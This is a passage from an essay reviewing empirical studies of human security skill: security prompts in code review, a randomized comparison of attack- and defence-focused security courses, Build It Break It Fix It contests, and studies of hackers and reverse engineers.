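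In *Code Reviewing as Methodology for Online Security Studies with Developers*, Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2021) likewise found that a security prompt had a significant effect on freelancers reviewing password-storage code. Almost half of the participants would have released the insecure code.

Most developers apparently do not have security in mind when they start a review. Braz and Bacchelli (2022), in *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, surveyed 182 people who review code. When asked what kinds of issue they focus on, only nine mentioned security. After security came up in the survey, 111 said they always considered it, though some may have said so only because it sounded responsible.

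A reviewer can know about an attack and still fail to think of it. In *Defying the Odds*, Andreina, Giesen and colleagues (2024) asked 35 developers to review a program for Solana, a blockchain platform on which programs hold and move digital money. The instructions did not mention security. One flaw was a missing signer check. The program never checked that an account's owner had approved a transaction, so an attacker could accept a bad offer on the owner's behalf. Twenty-five of the developers said they were fairly or completely confident that they could explain and fix flaws of this type, but only four noticed the one in the program.

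Similarly, 25 of the 47 people in Oliveira and colleagues' study knew about at least one of the vulnerabilities but did not recognize it in the code in front of them. The Berkeley experiment showed that telling people to look for problems does not guarantee that they will find them either.

### Why the checklists added so little

Neither checklist produced a significant improvement over the plain instruction. The paper's title, *Less is More*, somewhat overstates this evidence. For MD5, people with the short checklist did seven percentage points better than people with the instruction alone (95% confidence interval: 13 points worse to 28 points better). The experiment was too small to rule out that the checklist helps an extra quarter of reviewers, which would make it well worth using.

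Participants' comments point to a limit on what a checklist can do. Some said it had made them go back and notice something they had overlooked. One had not noticed which hashing method the code used, then saw the question and remembered the problem with MD5. But most of the people who explained why the checklist had not helped them find this flaw said they lacked the knowledge. One had estimated during the review that MD5 "was a good choice". A question about whether the hashing method is strong is useful only to a reviewer who knows which methods are weak or takes the trouble to find out. (One participant did search the web for the strength of MD5.)

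Other reviewers read the checklist only after finishing their review, or ignored it. The researchers therefore tested the effect of receiving a checklist, which may differ from the effect of using one carefully.

### "Seven times" and "eight times" more likely

The 2021 paper reports that developers were seven times more likely to find the injection than the negative number, and the 2022 paper reports that instructed reviewers were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability. Both figures are odds ratios, which are much larger than ratios of probabilities when success is common. They can't be ratios of probabilities, because seven times 21% is almost 150%.

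| | Found | Not found | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection, first review | 52 | 28 | 1.86 | 65% |
| Negative number, first review | 14 | 52 | 0.27 | 21% |
| Any flaw, with instructions | 84 | 33 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Any flaw, without instructions | 8 | 25 | 0.32 | 24% |

In the 2021 experiment, the odds ratio is about 6.9 (1.86 / 0.27) and the ratio of probabilities is about 3.1 (65% / 21%). In the 2022 experiment, the odds ratio is about 8 (2.55 / 0.32) and the ratio of probabilities is about 3 (72% / 24%).

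For MD5 alone, the probability also roughly tripled, from 21% to 62%. For the password in the log, the ratio is about 15, but only one uninstructed person found it. If one more had, the ratio would have been about 8.

Still, one sentence of instruction produced a threefold improvement. None of the studies of experience found anything that made so much difference with so little effort.

### Better judgement or more suspicion

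The instruction might have made reviewers better at telling dangerous code from harmless code, or only more willing to object. Neither Zurich paper reports how often people flagged harmless code, so nobody can calculate d′ from the published results.

The number of extra false alarms could be large. Suppose the instruction only lowered reviewers' threshold for raising an alarm. Under the standard signal detection model, a rise in the hit rate from 21% to 62% means the threshold fell by about 1.1 standard deviations. A reviewer who had flagged 2% of harmless places would then flag about 17% of them. In a program with 50 harmless places that might arouse suspicion, false reports would rise from one to eight or nine.

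The instruction may also have improved judgement. A reviewer thinking about clarity might ask whether the message in the error log is easy to understand, while one thinking about security might ask who can read it. The second question gives the reviewer a reason to object to this line and not to the harmless ones around it. Both effects could have occurred together.

The gap between the injection and the negative number in the 2021 experiment is more likely to have arisen because the injection looked more suspicious than because of response bias. Everyone had the same instructions and nobody knew which flaw they had been given, so the two groups should have been equally ready to raise an alarm on average.

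### Whether reviewers need to have attacked anything

These results give some support to the view that defenders should learn to attack. Reviewers did far better with a flaw whose attack was well known, and some of those who found the injection flaw said they had exploited one themselves. Braz and colleagues suggest that attack scenarios are easier to remember than general advice about what to check, and that teachers should use more of them. Participants in the study by Oliveira and colleagues also did best on SQL injection. They did worst on a flaw in how Python programs make secure connections, which had first appeared in vulnerability databases only about a year earlier. Participants who knew more of the vulnerabilities tended to score higher (correlation 0.4).

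These results suggest that security knowledge helps reviewers, but people can get that knowledge from a textbook. Most of those who recognized the injection probably had not learned about it by breaking into databases for a living. Of the 146 participants, only one gave their job as penetration tester and one as bug bounty hunter. Even if both were in the injection group and found the flaw, 50 of the other 78 people in that group (64%) also found it.

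The results for the 2022 flaws support the same conclusion. The reviewers who noticed MD5 mostly said they already knew it was unsafe, a fact anyone can learn quickly without cracking passwords. The only uninstructed reviewer who noticed the password in the log worked at a bank and credited the company's warning emails about logging sensitive information.

However, the experiments do not show that practice at attacking is useless. The researchers asked about security courses, past incidents, tools and habits, but their list of measures did not include practice at exploiting vulnerabilities, so they would have recorded a software developer who hacks at weekends simply as a software developer.

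One recent study casts doubt even on the value of knowledge. In *Software Vulnerabilities as Cognitive Blindspots*, Ivory, Towse and colleagues (2026) gave 37 freelance programmers short Python puzzles, some of which contained a vulnerability. Programming experience and cybersecurity expertise made little difference to how well people handled the vulnerable puzzles. But the sample was small, and the researchers chose its size to test whether vulnerable puzzles were harder than safe ones, not to compare experts with beginners. They also advertised the task as general code review so that people wouldn't be prompted to look for security problems. If knowledge helps mainly when reviewers are thinking about security and already know the particular flaw, a study like this could easily find no effect of general expertise.

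Experience of attacking would be most likely to help with the negative-number flaw, because reviewers could not rely on a famous example and had to work out for themselves how someone might abuse the program, as exploit writers regularly do. But a reviewer who has learned the defensive rule of checking the range of every number a user supplies would also find the flaw, and several of the successful participants described doing something like that.

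Researchers could compare the two kinds of preparation by giving this code to two groups with similar programming experience and security knowledge, only one of which had practiced attacking. They would need about 42 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 21% to 50%. They would also need to include harmless versions of the code to measure false alarms.

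## Teaching attack or teaching defence: a randomized comparison

The Zurich researchers chose which flaw each reviewer saw and what instructions they read, but did not control what the reviewers had learned beforehand. Mink's German doctoral thesis comparing ways to teach IT security, *Vergleich von Lehransätzen für die Ausbildung in IT-Sicherheit* (2009), describes an experiment that controlled this by randomly assigning students to an attack course or a defence course. He ran it in March 2007 at RWTH Aachen, a technical university in Germany. The students who learned to attack did slightly better, but the experiment was far too small to show whether the teaching was the reason.

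### Why some teachers start with attack

Mink belonged to a group that already favoured teaching attack. Dornseif, Gärtner and colleagues (2005), including Mink, complained in *An Offensive Approach to Teaching Information Security* that university security courses were often too theoretical or out of date. The year before the experiment, Mink and Freiling (2006) posed its question in the title of their paper, *Is Attack Better Than Defense?*, and Freiling went on to supervise the thesis.

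Mink thinks attack exercises motivate students because a single break-in proves that a system is insecure, whereas no demonstration can prove that it is secure. He also points out that good ciphers appeared only after researchers began publicly trying to break ciphers, and that car makers use crash tests to make cars safer. A crash test helps by revealing weaknesses in the car, regardless of who runs the test. These examples are a good argument for attacking the systems you want to protect, but they don't show that people who learn to attack get better at protecting other systems.

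Kranch found that attack and defence courses cover mostly the same concepts. He also judged which kind of course treats each concept in more depth, and counted 32 that belong mainly to attack courses and 13 mainly to defence courses. The 13 include monitoring and breach recovery, which are a large part of many defenders' work.

His figures support starting with attack more than teaching it throughout. Attack material covered 35 of the 38 basic concepts listed for a first course, while defence material covered 33. Attack material covered 37 of the 44 items on a list of what students should know by the end of a degree, while defence material covered 43.

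Kranch also cites a review of 24 studies in which game-like teaching made students more engaged. This is a reason to use games, but games can teach defence as well as attack. Kranch describes exercises in which student teams protect a network from a team of attackers, and says these were the first games designed for teaching cybersecurity.

He also wrote that no earlier research had compared the two kinds of teaching, although Mink's thesis had appeared ten years before.

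### Two courses with the same lectures

Mink advertised a single three-day introduction to IT security. He did not tell applicants that it was an experiment or that it came in two versions, so they could not choose between them. More than 100 people applied for at most 48 places. Mink admitted only students aged 30 or under and gave priority to people he had accepted for a cancelled course the year before.

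Applicants took a written test with 19 multiple-choice questions. Mink classed those who scored at least 20 of the 41 points as having high prior knowledge and the rest as having low, then randomly divided each category between the two courses. The resulting groups were well matched on prior knowledge. In the low category, the average score before the course was 13.2 in the attack group and 14.0 in the defence group. In the high category, the averages were 26.0 and 25.8. The percentages he reports imply that 22 people completed the attack course and 21 the defence course.

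Both groups heard the same lectures, each about half an hour long. Only the practical exercises differed.

| Topic | Attack course only | Defence course only | Both courses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux security | Advanced password cracking; erasing the traces of a break-in | Setting password rules; searching for traces of a break-in | Cracking the passwords of the machine's users |
| Software | Exploiting errors in how programs handle memory and timing | Finding and correcting errors in source code | Trying out a memory error |
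| Networks | Intercepting passwords; faking network addresses | Detecting interception; setting up secure remote login and email encryption | Scanning other machines; watching network traffic |
| Malware | Installing a second rootkit and a Trojan horse | Checking for altered files; searching for rootkits | Installing a rootkit |

A rootkit is malware that hides files and running programs from the owner of the machine.

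The attack and defence courses overlapped. Students in the defence course also cracked passwords and installed a rootkit. Mink could not think of a sensible attack exercise on firewalls or a sensible defence exercise on web security, so both groups did the same work on those topics. On web security, both attacked WebGoat, a deliberately insecure practice website. Exercises differed in only five of the eight teaching modules, and each module's exercises took about an hour, including tasks both groups did. The two groups' practice therefore differed for less than about five hours in total.

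### Securing a compromised machine

At the end of the third day, students had 50 minutes to secure a Linux computer that they had supposedly taken over from another administrator. They had a sheet describing which network services the company allowed, what its password rules were and how the firewall should work. Mink had planted 12 problems and added three configuration tasks, each worth one point, with half a point for an incomplete solution.

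Some of the machine's problems were signs that an intruder had already been there: a hidden rootkit, an extra user with full administrator rights and a network sniffer, which records passing traffic. Others were flaws that a future intruder could exploit, such as weak passwords, unnecessary network services and a log directory that any user could alter.

One problem on the test was a false alarm. Mink created a harmless file with a name that made a malware scanner report a rootkit. To get full credit, students had to find the file, look inside and recognize that there was no rootkit. Apart from this item, the test did not measure how often people treated harmless things as dangerous, so nobody can calculate d′ from the scores.

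Many of the items resembled exercises that only the defence students had done, such as configuring secure remote login, detecting a sniffer and checking for altered files. If practice on similar tasks were all that mattered, the defence students should have had an advantage.

| Average score, of 15 | Attack course | Defence course | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 6.11 | 5.70 | +0.41 |
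| High prior knowledge | 6.82 | 5.96 | +0.86 |
| Low prior knowledge | 5.41 | 5.45 | −0.04 |

The attack students' lead amounts to less than half a problem, and chance could easily have produced it (p = 0.529).

The attack course seems to have helped only students who already knew a lot. The gap between the courses was 0.90 points larger for them than for beginners, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.489, 95% confidence interval about −1.7 to +3.5). Mink suggests that defence teaching may suit beginners and attack teaching may suit more advanced students, which would contradict Kranch's advice to start with attack. But beginners did almost equally well in both courses, so the data give no particular reason to think that defence teaching suits them better.

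Students who began with more knowledge scored 0.96 points higher on average, a larger difference than the one between the two courses, though it was not significant (p = 0.145). Mink also could not assign prior knowledge at random, so these students may have had more practice with Linux or more interest in the subject.

### How large a benefit the experiment could have detected

The size of effect that an experiment can detect depends partly on how much individual scores vary, which Mink's confidence intervals make it possible to work out. The 95% interval for the average score was 5.2 to 7.0 in the attack group and 4.7 to 6.75 in the defence group. Half the width of such an interval is about 2.1 standard errors for groups of this size, and the standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people. This gives:

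attack group: 0.90 / 2.08 × √22 ≈ 2.0 points

defence group: 1.03 / 2.09 × √21 ≈ 2.3 points

With a standard deviation of about 2.1 overall, the standard error of the difference between the groups is:

2.1 × √(1/22 + 1/21) ≈ 0.64 points

A true difference has to be about 2.8 times its standard error, or 1.8 points here, to have an 80% chance of reaching significance. The attack group's average would have had to be almost a third higher than the defence group's 5.7, which is a lot to expect from less than five hours of different exercises.

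If the true benefit were exactly the 0.41 points that Mink observed, an experiment of this size would detect it only about one time in ten. For an 80% chance, the number of students in each group would have to be:

2 × (2.8 × 2.1 / 0.41)² ≈ 411

The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.9 to +1.7 points, so the results are compatible with the attack course lowering scores by 16% or raising them by 30%.

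Judging by the lower limit, the attack students probably didn't do much worse for having spent less time practising the skills in the final test. This is some evidence against the worry that teaching defenders to attack wastes time they could have spent on defence. However, this reading assumes that the two courses ran equally well, which they did not.

### Which problems students looked for first

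Mink used the students' notes and the commands they typed to reconstruct the order in which they found the problems. The attack students tended to look for rootkits first, and they found the sniffer earlier and more often. The defence students were quicker to check for weak passwords and unnecessary network services.

This result best supports the idea of an attacker's mindset. The defence students knew from practice how to search for rootkits and detect sniffers, but they left both until later. Mink suspects that the attack students had a better sense of which threats were serious. Looking for a rootkit first is also sensible, because it may be hiding other evidence.

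The attack students may have looked for rootkits simply because they had just been thinking about them. Malware was the last topic before the final test, and they had spent part of that session installing an additional rootkit. A test several weeks later would have shown whether the habit lasted.

Mink's ranking also mixes how early students found a problem with how many found it. He gave each student's first find a value of 1, their second a value of 2 and so on, and gave 16 for every problem a student missed. He then added the values for each problem. A problem that one student found first and the other 21 missed would score 337 (1 + 21 × 16) and come near the end of the group's order. He did not test whether the two groups' orders differed by more than chance.

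Changing the order did not clearly improve the result. The attack students may have caught more of the malware, but the defence students made up most of the difference elsewhere.

### The written test favoured the attack course

After the course, students retook the written test. Averaged across the two levels of prior knowledge, the attack students' scores rose from 19.6 to 28.2 points out of 41, while the defence students' scores rose from 19.9 to 25.5. Mink describes these as improvements of 44% and 28%.

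He ran significance tests only on the practical test, but the intervals he published allow a rough calculation for the written test. The attack students finished about 2.7 points ahead on it, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 5.1, so chance alone does not explain their lead very well.

The choice of questions may be a better explanation. Ten of the 19 concern attacks, malware or exploitable flaws. They cover, for example, what a sniffer does, how to flood a server with half-open connections and which program can launch an attack from many machines at once. Seven concern protection, such as encrypting email and detecting intruders, and the other two are general. Later questions carried more points, and most of the ten attack questions came late in the test, so those ten were probably worth well over half the total.

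Both groups had heard lectures on the main attack topics, but the attack students had extra practice with sniffers, rootkits and errors in memory and timing, all of which came up in the questions. The defence students' extra practice with secure login and encrypted email helped mainly with two early questions, which were easy and worth few points. Mink did not compare the groups question by question, so the size of the attack students' advantage from their extra practice is unknown.

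The attack students probably did gain more of the security knowledge the test measured, which makes their small gain on the practical task more striking.

Mink also asked about attitudes. Eight of the 22 attack students said their own computer was insecure, compared with three of the 21 defence students, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.16 on Fisher's exact test). He calculates that the attack course raised security awareness 46% more than the defence course did, but the difference was small in absolute terms. The average gain was about 2.5 points compared with 1.8, on a scale from −12 to 24. The attack students with low prior knowledge had also started about four points below their counterparts in the defence course, which left them more room to improve.

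### A bad week for the defence course

The defence course ran first, and the software that simulated the students' Linux machines crashed repeatedly and filled the computers' disks. Lectures started late, the teachers shortened some exercises, and they sometimes had no time to go through the solutions. In the attack course a week later, machines still crashed occasionally, but the teachers knew how to prevent the disks from filling up and kept to the timetable. Mink adds that they also lectured better the second time.

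All of this would favour the attack students, and could easily account for a lead of 0.41 points.

The teachers also knew the hypothesis, and teachers who expect one group to do better may encourage it more without realizing. Mink argues that this very probably had no effect, because three people shared the teaching and each taught the same topics in both courses. This prevents one course from getting the better teachers, but it would not help if all three expected the attack students to do better. He suggests that future researchers find teachers who don't know the hypothesis, or use standardized online lessons.

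The attack students could also have heard about the final test in advance, since most of the participants studied at Aachen and the defence students took the same test a week earlier.

The overlap between the courses would have had the opposite effect. Mink concedes that neither was clearly an attack course or a defence course, partly because administrators use many of the same tools as hackers. If attack practice helps, giving the defence students a lot of it would have hidden some of the benefit. We cannot tell whether this outweighed the effect of the trouble in the first week.

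Random assignment could not solve these problems, because each group spent three days together in one room, and anything that went wrong there could affect the whole group. Even with 411 students in each course, the study would only give a precise comparison of two particular weeks. It would be better to run about 20 small courses of each kind and alternate which kind runs first.

They would also need a final test that students from either course had an equal chance of passing. Mink gives the log directory as an example. Attack students learn that intruders erase their traces from the logs, and defence students learn that logs contain valuable information about the system, so both should be able to work out that ordinary users must not be able to alter the logs.

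Mink concludes that his data do not settle whether teaching attack is better. He still says, from his experience as a teacher, that it gives students a better understanding of security problems, and he recommends adding it to defence teaching. His experience may be a good guide, but the experiment was meant to test whether that impression is correct.

### The 2008 rerun

Mink repeated the experiment in early 2008, running a pair of courses at the University of Mannheim and then another pair at Aachen. He separated the two kinds of teaching more sharply than before. For instance, only the attack students used password crackers, while the defence students spent more time on password rules. Participants took the first written test in the classroom instead of at home, where they could have looked up the answers. Several weeks later, Mink sent them another questionnaire, offering chocolate to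 everyone who returned it and a prize draw for a USB stick. Nearly all of them replied.

These changes dealt with some of the weaknesses of the 2007 study, and two pairs of courses give better evidence than one. But the changes also prevented Mink from combining the new data with the old. He had not finished the analysis when he submitted his thesis, and planned to publish it separately.

Mink and Greifeneder (2010), in *Evaluation of the Offensive Approach in Information Security Education*, reported "a tendency in favor of the offensive approach". Greifeneder, a social psychologist, had helped run the 2008 courses and analyse the results. The abstract does not give the size of the tendency or say which year's data it describes. The word "tendency" is little help, because Mink's thesis also uses it for the 2007 result, which was well within the range of chance.

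### Later hacking exercises

More recent studies that tested hacking exercises on people had much less ambitious aims. The two described here did not measure whether participants became better at finding flaws or intruders.

*Cyber Security Training 2.0* (Huber, Kohlegger and colleagues, 2025) measured knowledge of SQL injection in 28 people randomly assigned to learn about it from either theory alone or the same theory plus practical exercises. Those who did the exercises gained 5.86 points on average, significantly more than the 2.21 points gained by the others.

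These figures are odd, since the researchers say the test had a maximum of five points. The totals may include questions about cross-site scripting, which the original study also covered, but the researchers do not explain the discrepancy.

Even if the gains are correct, they show only that adding attack exercises to theory helped. The people who did the exercises presumably spent longer on the subject, and no group practised defending against SQL injection instead, so an hour of repairing vulnerable code might have worked just as well.

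The researchers also asked one question about an unfamiliar situation to test whether people could transfer what they had learned. Scores on this question rose by almost the same amount with exercises (0.79 points) as without (0.64 points; p = 0.286). A single question is a poor test of transfer, but the argument for teaching attack depends on transfer, because a defender who has practised one attack needs to recognize others.

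The other study measured motivation. In *Security Awareness Training Through Experiencing the Adversarial Mindset* (2023), Dalgaard, Janssen and colleagues had 34 office workers without a background in IT break into an imaginary company. Following step-by-step instructions, participants used real hacking tools to enter a server with outdated software. There they found old passwords, worked out the pattern one employee used and guessed that person's current password. The session, including questionnaires, typically took just under an hour.

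Afterwards, participants were more inclined to follow their employer's security rules (6.44 on a seven-point scale, up from 6.13) and more convinced that their actions could make a difference (6.01, up from 5.67). Both increases were significant but modest, partly because the initial scores were already high. There was no control group, so a video about weak passwords might have had the same effect. Participants may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, having just finished a security exercise. Dalgaard and colleagues acknowledge that future studies should include a control group and measure what people do.

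Participants' sense of danger changed more. Their rating of the probability of a security breach rose from 5.07 to 6.23, and their rating of its severity rose from 4.67 to 5.98. One said they were "pretty shocked how easy it was". A little alarm is probably useful for office workers who reuse passwords, but it could simply lead someone whose job is to sort dangerous events from harmless ones to flag more events as dangerous.

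## People who break software: building contests and professional hackers

The attack exercises in the classroom studies lasted hours or days. In Build It, Break It, Fix It, a contest created largely by researchers at the University of Maryland, people spend weeks writing software and attacking it. Parker, Hicks and colleagues analysed three of these contests from 2015 and 2016 in *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (2019). Most of the contestants had just completed a series of online courses on software security and cryptography, and they averaged more than nine years of programming experience. University students joined the second and third contests.

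### How the contests work

Each phase lasts about two weeks. In the first, teams write a program to a published specification in any programming language. Automatic tests check that it works and measure its performance. Parker and colleagues gave 50 points for passing each test of a required feature, 25 for each test of an optional one, and up to 50 for each performance test, depending on where the program fell between the worst and best entries. If the slowest program takes ten seconds and the fastest takes two, one that takes four seconds earns 50 × (10 − 4) / (10 − 2), or 37.5 points.

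In the second phase, teams get the source code of every program that passed the required tests, and try to break it. They have to submit a test that makes the program fail, not just report a suspicious line. For ordinary bugs, the contest software also runs the test on a reference program written by the organizers, and accepts it only if the reference program passes. An ordinary bug earns the attackers 25 points, a crash caused by a memory error earns 50, and a more serious security failure, such as leaking private data, earns 100. The builders lose the same amount. Teams that find the same flaw share the points, so flaws that others miss are worth more.

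In the third phase, the builders repair their programs. If one repair fixes several failed tests, those tests count as one flaw and the builders get the extra points back. Most teams were not very interested in doing this, and repairs covered only 23% to 45% of the accepted bug reports, depending on the contest, even though the organizers changed the prizes for the last contest to encourage repairs.

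| Contest | Program | Teams that attacked | Had built a working entry | Had not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2015 | A tamper-proof log for an art gallery's security system | 65 | 58 | 7 |
| Autumn 2015 | A cash machine and a bank that exchange messages | 43 | 35 | 8 |
| Autumn 2016 | A database that controls what each user may see or change | 33 | 22 | 11 |

### Successful builders found more security flaws

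Parker and colleagues used linear regression to relate the number of security bugs a team found to the team's background. Teams that had built a working entry found about four more bugs than teams that had not (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 7.92, p = 0.045). Each additional team member was associated with about 1.2 more bugs, so the difference associated with having built a working entry was roughly the same as that for three extra members.

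The final model of security bugs found kept neither average years of programming experience nor the use of advanced tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program many unusual inputs. Years of programming were also dropped from the model of which entries contained a security bug, where the choice of language mattered much more. Attackers found security bugs in 17 of the 21 programs written in C or C++, languages in which memory errors are easy to make.

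The evidence for the builders' advantage is fairly weak. It comes from comparing 115 teams with only 26 others, and the whole model explains about 20% of the variation in how many bugs teams found. The researchers also tried every combination of candidate factors and kept the one that fitted best, which tends to make the factors in it look more significant than they are.

An earlier conference paper, also called *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (2016), reported a larger advantage of 5.4 bugs (p = 0.012) from the first two contests. The journal version includes the same 108 teams, so it does not independently confirm that result. The fall from 5.4 to 4.0 suggests that the advantage was small in the third contest. A contest's weight in the estimate is roughly the number of builders times the number of non-builders, divided by the number of teams. The first two contests therefore have a combined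 weight of 12.8 and the third has a weight of 7.3, which implies an advantage of about 1.6 bugs in the third contest. This figure is very rough, and the true value could easily be zero or much larger.

A quirk in the third contest's rules may have affected the result by letting attackers pass off ordinary bugs as security failures. The researchers reclassified these bugs afterwards, but attackers might have looked harder for real security flaws if the loophole had not existed.

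### Why the result does not work in reverse

Parker and colleagues suggest that building a program teaches people how similar programs can fail. A team that has struggled to stop someone tampering with messages between a cash machine and a bank can guess where other teams struggled. It also has a working program to experiment on and perhaps a set of tests to reuse.

This benefit comes from having built the same program to the same specification in the previous few weeks. It resembles the advantage Chromium OS reviewers had when they already knew the file. Someone who had spent those weeks building a different program might have done no better than the teams without a working entry.

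Ability could also explain the result. Of the 26 teams without a working entry, 18 had tried to build one and failed. They may have been weaker programmers, as the researchers acknowledge, or have had less time for the contest.

Even if building programs did make people better at breaking them, the reverse might not be true. The contests cannot test this, because everyone built first. Testing it would have required randomly assigning some teams to attack programs before writing their own, then comparing how secure the resulting programs were. Some teams did repair their programs after the attacks, but too few for the results to be a good measure of skill.

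But the second phase resembles security code review, and it provides some information about false alarms. The contest software accepted 38% of the bug reports in the first contest, 67% in the second and 55% in the third. A rejected report is not always a false alarm, though, because the team may have found a real flaw but written a faulty test for it. Parker and colleagues do not say whether successful builders had a larger share of their reports accepted than other teams, so their extra finds could reflect better judgement or just more attempts.

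### Which flaws student attackers found

In *Understanding the How and the Why*, Fulton, Votipka and colleagues (2022) followed 14 student teams through a three-week version of the contest. The teams built software to control the lights, sensors and other devices in a home. They had to explain each change and each attack in writing, so the researchers could see what the teams were trying to do as well as whether they succeeded.

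The hardest part was managing permissions. Suppose Alice lets Bob control the heating, and Bob lets Carol control it. If Alice withdraws Bob's permission, Carol must lose hers too, unless someone else also gave it to her. Some teams never checked this chain. Others checked it but misunderstood the rule, so Carol lost her permission even when Dan had separately granted it. A third kind of flaw was a simple programming mistake, such as failing to check for a missing value, which let an attacker crash the program.

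| Cause of the flaw | Present after building | Exploited by another team |
|---|---|---|
| Protection left out | 29 | 20 (69%) |
| Requirement or security concept misunderstood | 25 | 17 (68%) |
| Programming mistake | 25 | 22 (88%) |

Attackers usually came across the programming mistakes while testing for something else. One team was attacking the way other programs passed on permissions when it discovered that a rival had left in a debugging change that broke a security rule. Attackers also tended to find missing permission checks by accident, while testing related rules. But to exploit a misunderstanding, they generally had to understand the rule themselves and write a test for that error.

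With only 79 flaws, the higher success rate for mistakes could be due to chance. The written explanations are better evidence that the flaws called for different kinds of searching. They also suggest that attackers can find many flaws through broad, persistent testing, without special insight. Fulton and colleagues think developers could find most of the mistakes this way with very little security training.

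Counting flaws can also exaggerate how many people understood them. Attackers exploited 14 missing checks on the chain of permissions, but those attackers came from only two teams. Once a team has thought of a test, it can try the same test on every other program. The same may be true of the larger contests, where Parker and colleagues noticed that attackers could easily reuse tests on the database programs.

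Four teams wrote thorough tests for other people's programs after failing to test their own thoroughly. They probably ran out of time while building, but they clearly could write such tests. Playing the attacker may therefore have changed their behavior more than their knowledge. Telling them to attack their own programs before handing them in, and giving them enough time, might have had the same effect.

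Being attacked helped the builders more directly. One team twice edited code containing a misunderstanding without noticing the problem, and repaired it only after another team exploited it. Teams repaired 14 of the 17 misunderstandings that others exploited. As with Mink's crash tests, though, defenders can get this benefit when someone else does the attacking.

The students provide little evidence about the effect of experience, because every team had at least one member who described themselves as a novice in secure development, and the researchers found little variation between teams. Evidence about people with years of practice has to come from studies of professionals.

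### Hackers and software testers

Daniel Votipka, who worked on both Parker's and Fulton's studies, had earlier led interviews with 25 software testers and white-hat (law-abiding) hackers. Usually, testers look for bugs before a program is released and hackers look afterwards.

The two groups described similar ways of working. They learned what a program did, decided which parts an attacker could reach, explored those parts and tried to recognize flaws. The researchers concluded that the groups got different results largely because their experience differed. Hackers had typically seen more kinds of vulnerabilities and so knew more about security.

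This fits the belief that hacking makes people better at finding flaws, but hackers also get that variety by reading published bug reports and talking to other hackers. A tester could do both without writing an exploit. If exposure to many past vulnerabilities is what matters, a company might get much of the benefit by regularly giving its testers well-explained bug reports.

The interviews are better evidence about how hackers and testers think they find flaws than about which group finds more, because the researchers did not give both groups the same program and count what each found. People also often cannot explain how they recognize something familiar, so interviews may miss an important part of the skill.

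### Watching reverse engineers

Researchers have studied this skill further by watching reverse engineers, who work out what a compiled program does without its source code. Hackers do this to find vulnerabilities, and defenders do it to understand malware.

In *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (Votipka, Rabin and colleagues, 2019), 16 people with at least three years' experience demonstrated how they had analysed a program of their choice. They began with an overview, for example by listing the pieces of text in the program and the system functions it used. They then scanned the parts that looked promising, guessed what each one did, and finally ran experiments to test those guesses.

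The participants relied heavily on patterns they had seen before. One noticed that a piece of malware contained the addresses of Microsoft, Google and Bing and tried to connect to each. Because he had seen other programs do the same, he concluded that it was checking for an internet connection and didn't have to work through every line.

To the researchers' surprise, malware analysts and people looking for vulnerabilities used much the same process. They differed mainly in which functions they examined. Vulnerability hunters concentrated on how a program managed memory, while malware analysts looked at its network connections. Someone who moved from attack to malware analysis could probably keep their general method but would have to learn new patterns. But only four of the 16 participants worked mainly on malware, and the researchers did not measure how well anyone performed.

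Nyre-Yu, Butler and Bolstad, in *A Task Analysis of Static Binary Reverse Engineering for Security*, asked experienced analysts to find a vulnerability in a small compiled program. Analysts at different levels of expertise went through similar kinds of thinking, but in no standard order. Any advantage experts have may therefore not come from a procedure that others could copy.

### Experts and novices on the same puzzles

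Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues (2022), in *RE-Mind*, measured performance directly by recording 72 people solving two puzzles modelled on hacking contests. In each, participants had to work out what would make a compiled program print a success message. Compiled programs can be divided into basic blocks, which are short runs of instructions that the computer executes from start to finish without branching. The website blurred everything except the block under the participant's mouse, so the researchers could tell what each person was reading.

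| | 39 novices | 33 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for both puzzles | 340 minutes | 92 minutes |
| Average number of visits to blocks | 4,326 | 1,368 |
| Blocks never viewed, of 155 (median) | 6 | 24 |
| Blocks dismissed after one look of under two seconds | 7% | 22% |
| Share of time spent on irrelevant functions, second puzzle | 8.6% | 8.3% |

The difference in time is partly circular. Among people who said they reverse engineered programs often or usually, the slowest took 172 minutes. Mantovani and colleagues classed everyone faster than that as an expert, so the experts were bound to be faster. People who finish sooner also have less time to revisit blocks or visit irrelevant ones, so the next three rows of the table are partly circular too.

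A fairer comparison replaces the researchers' definition of an expert with how often participants said, before they started, that they reverse engineered programs. Those who did so more often worked much faster. Participants who never did so took 301 minutes on average, those who sometimes did took 233, those who often did took 86, and the three who usually did took 40.

Experts seem to have saved time mostly by looking at the code fewer times. They moved through the program at nearly the same pace as novices, visiting about 15 blocks a minute compared with about 13. Novices kept returning to the same code, and unfamiliar instructions also slowed them down, sometimes in blocks only three instructions long.

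The researchers had expected experts to spend a smaller share of their time on irrelevant code, but the shares were almost identical. Experts did skip more blocks entirely, but they still looked at most of the 61 that were irrelevant to the solution. They were also much quicker to understand the code that mattered.

This is good evidence that people who practise reverse engineering are faster at it, but weak evidence about whether that practice helps them defend software. All the hacking-contest players were in the expert group, and the puzzles came from the kind of contest they played. The puzzles contained no vulnerabilities to detect. Mantovani and colleagues analysed only the people who solved both puzzles, leaving out 23 others who had signed up, so the results measure speed, not missed flaws or false alarms.

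### Does hacking teach recognition, or attract people who have it?

Practice probably explains at least part of the experts' advantage. People who reverse engineer programs every day have more opportunities to learn what an obscure processor instruction does, or that a program contacting three famous websites is probably testing its connection.

But the practice that teaches them may have little to do with exploitation, since a malware analyst who has never written an exploit also reads compiled code all day.

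Selection is also a serious possibility. Mantovani and colleagues recruited some of their participants by asking nine top hacking teams for players who usually solved difficult reverse engineering problems. Those players may well have been unusually good at such problems before they joined a team. The researchers also cite a 2006 experiment by Sutherland and colleagues in which people with more education and technical knowledge were better at reverse engineering simple programs. Hackers might have more of both before they start hacking.

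Researchers could test the two explanations by asking hackers which kinds of flaw they have exploited, then giving them and equally knowledgeable programmers a mixture of those kinds and others. If hackers learn to recognize flaws by exploiting them, they should have a large advantage on the kinds they have exploited and a smaller one on the rest. If they are simply talented, their advantage should be similar on both.

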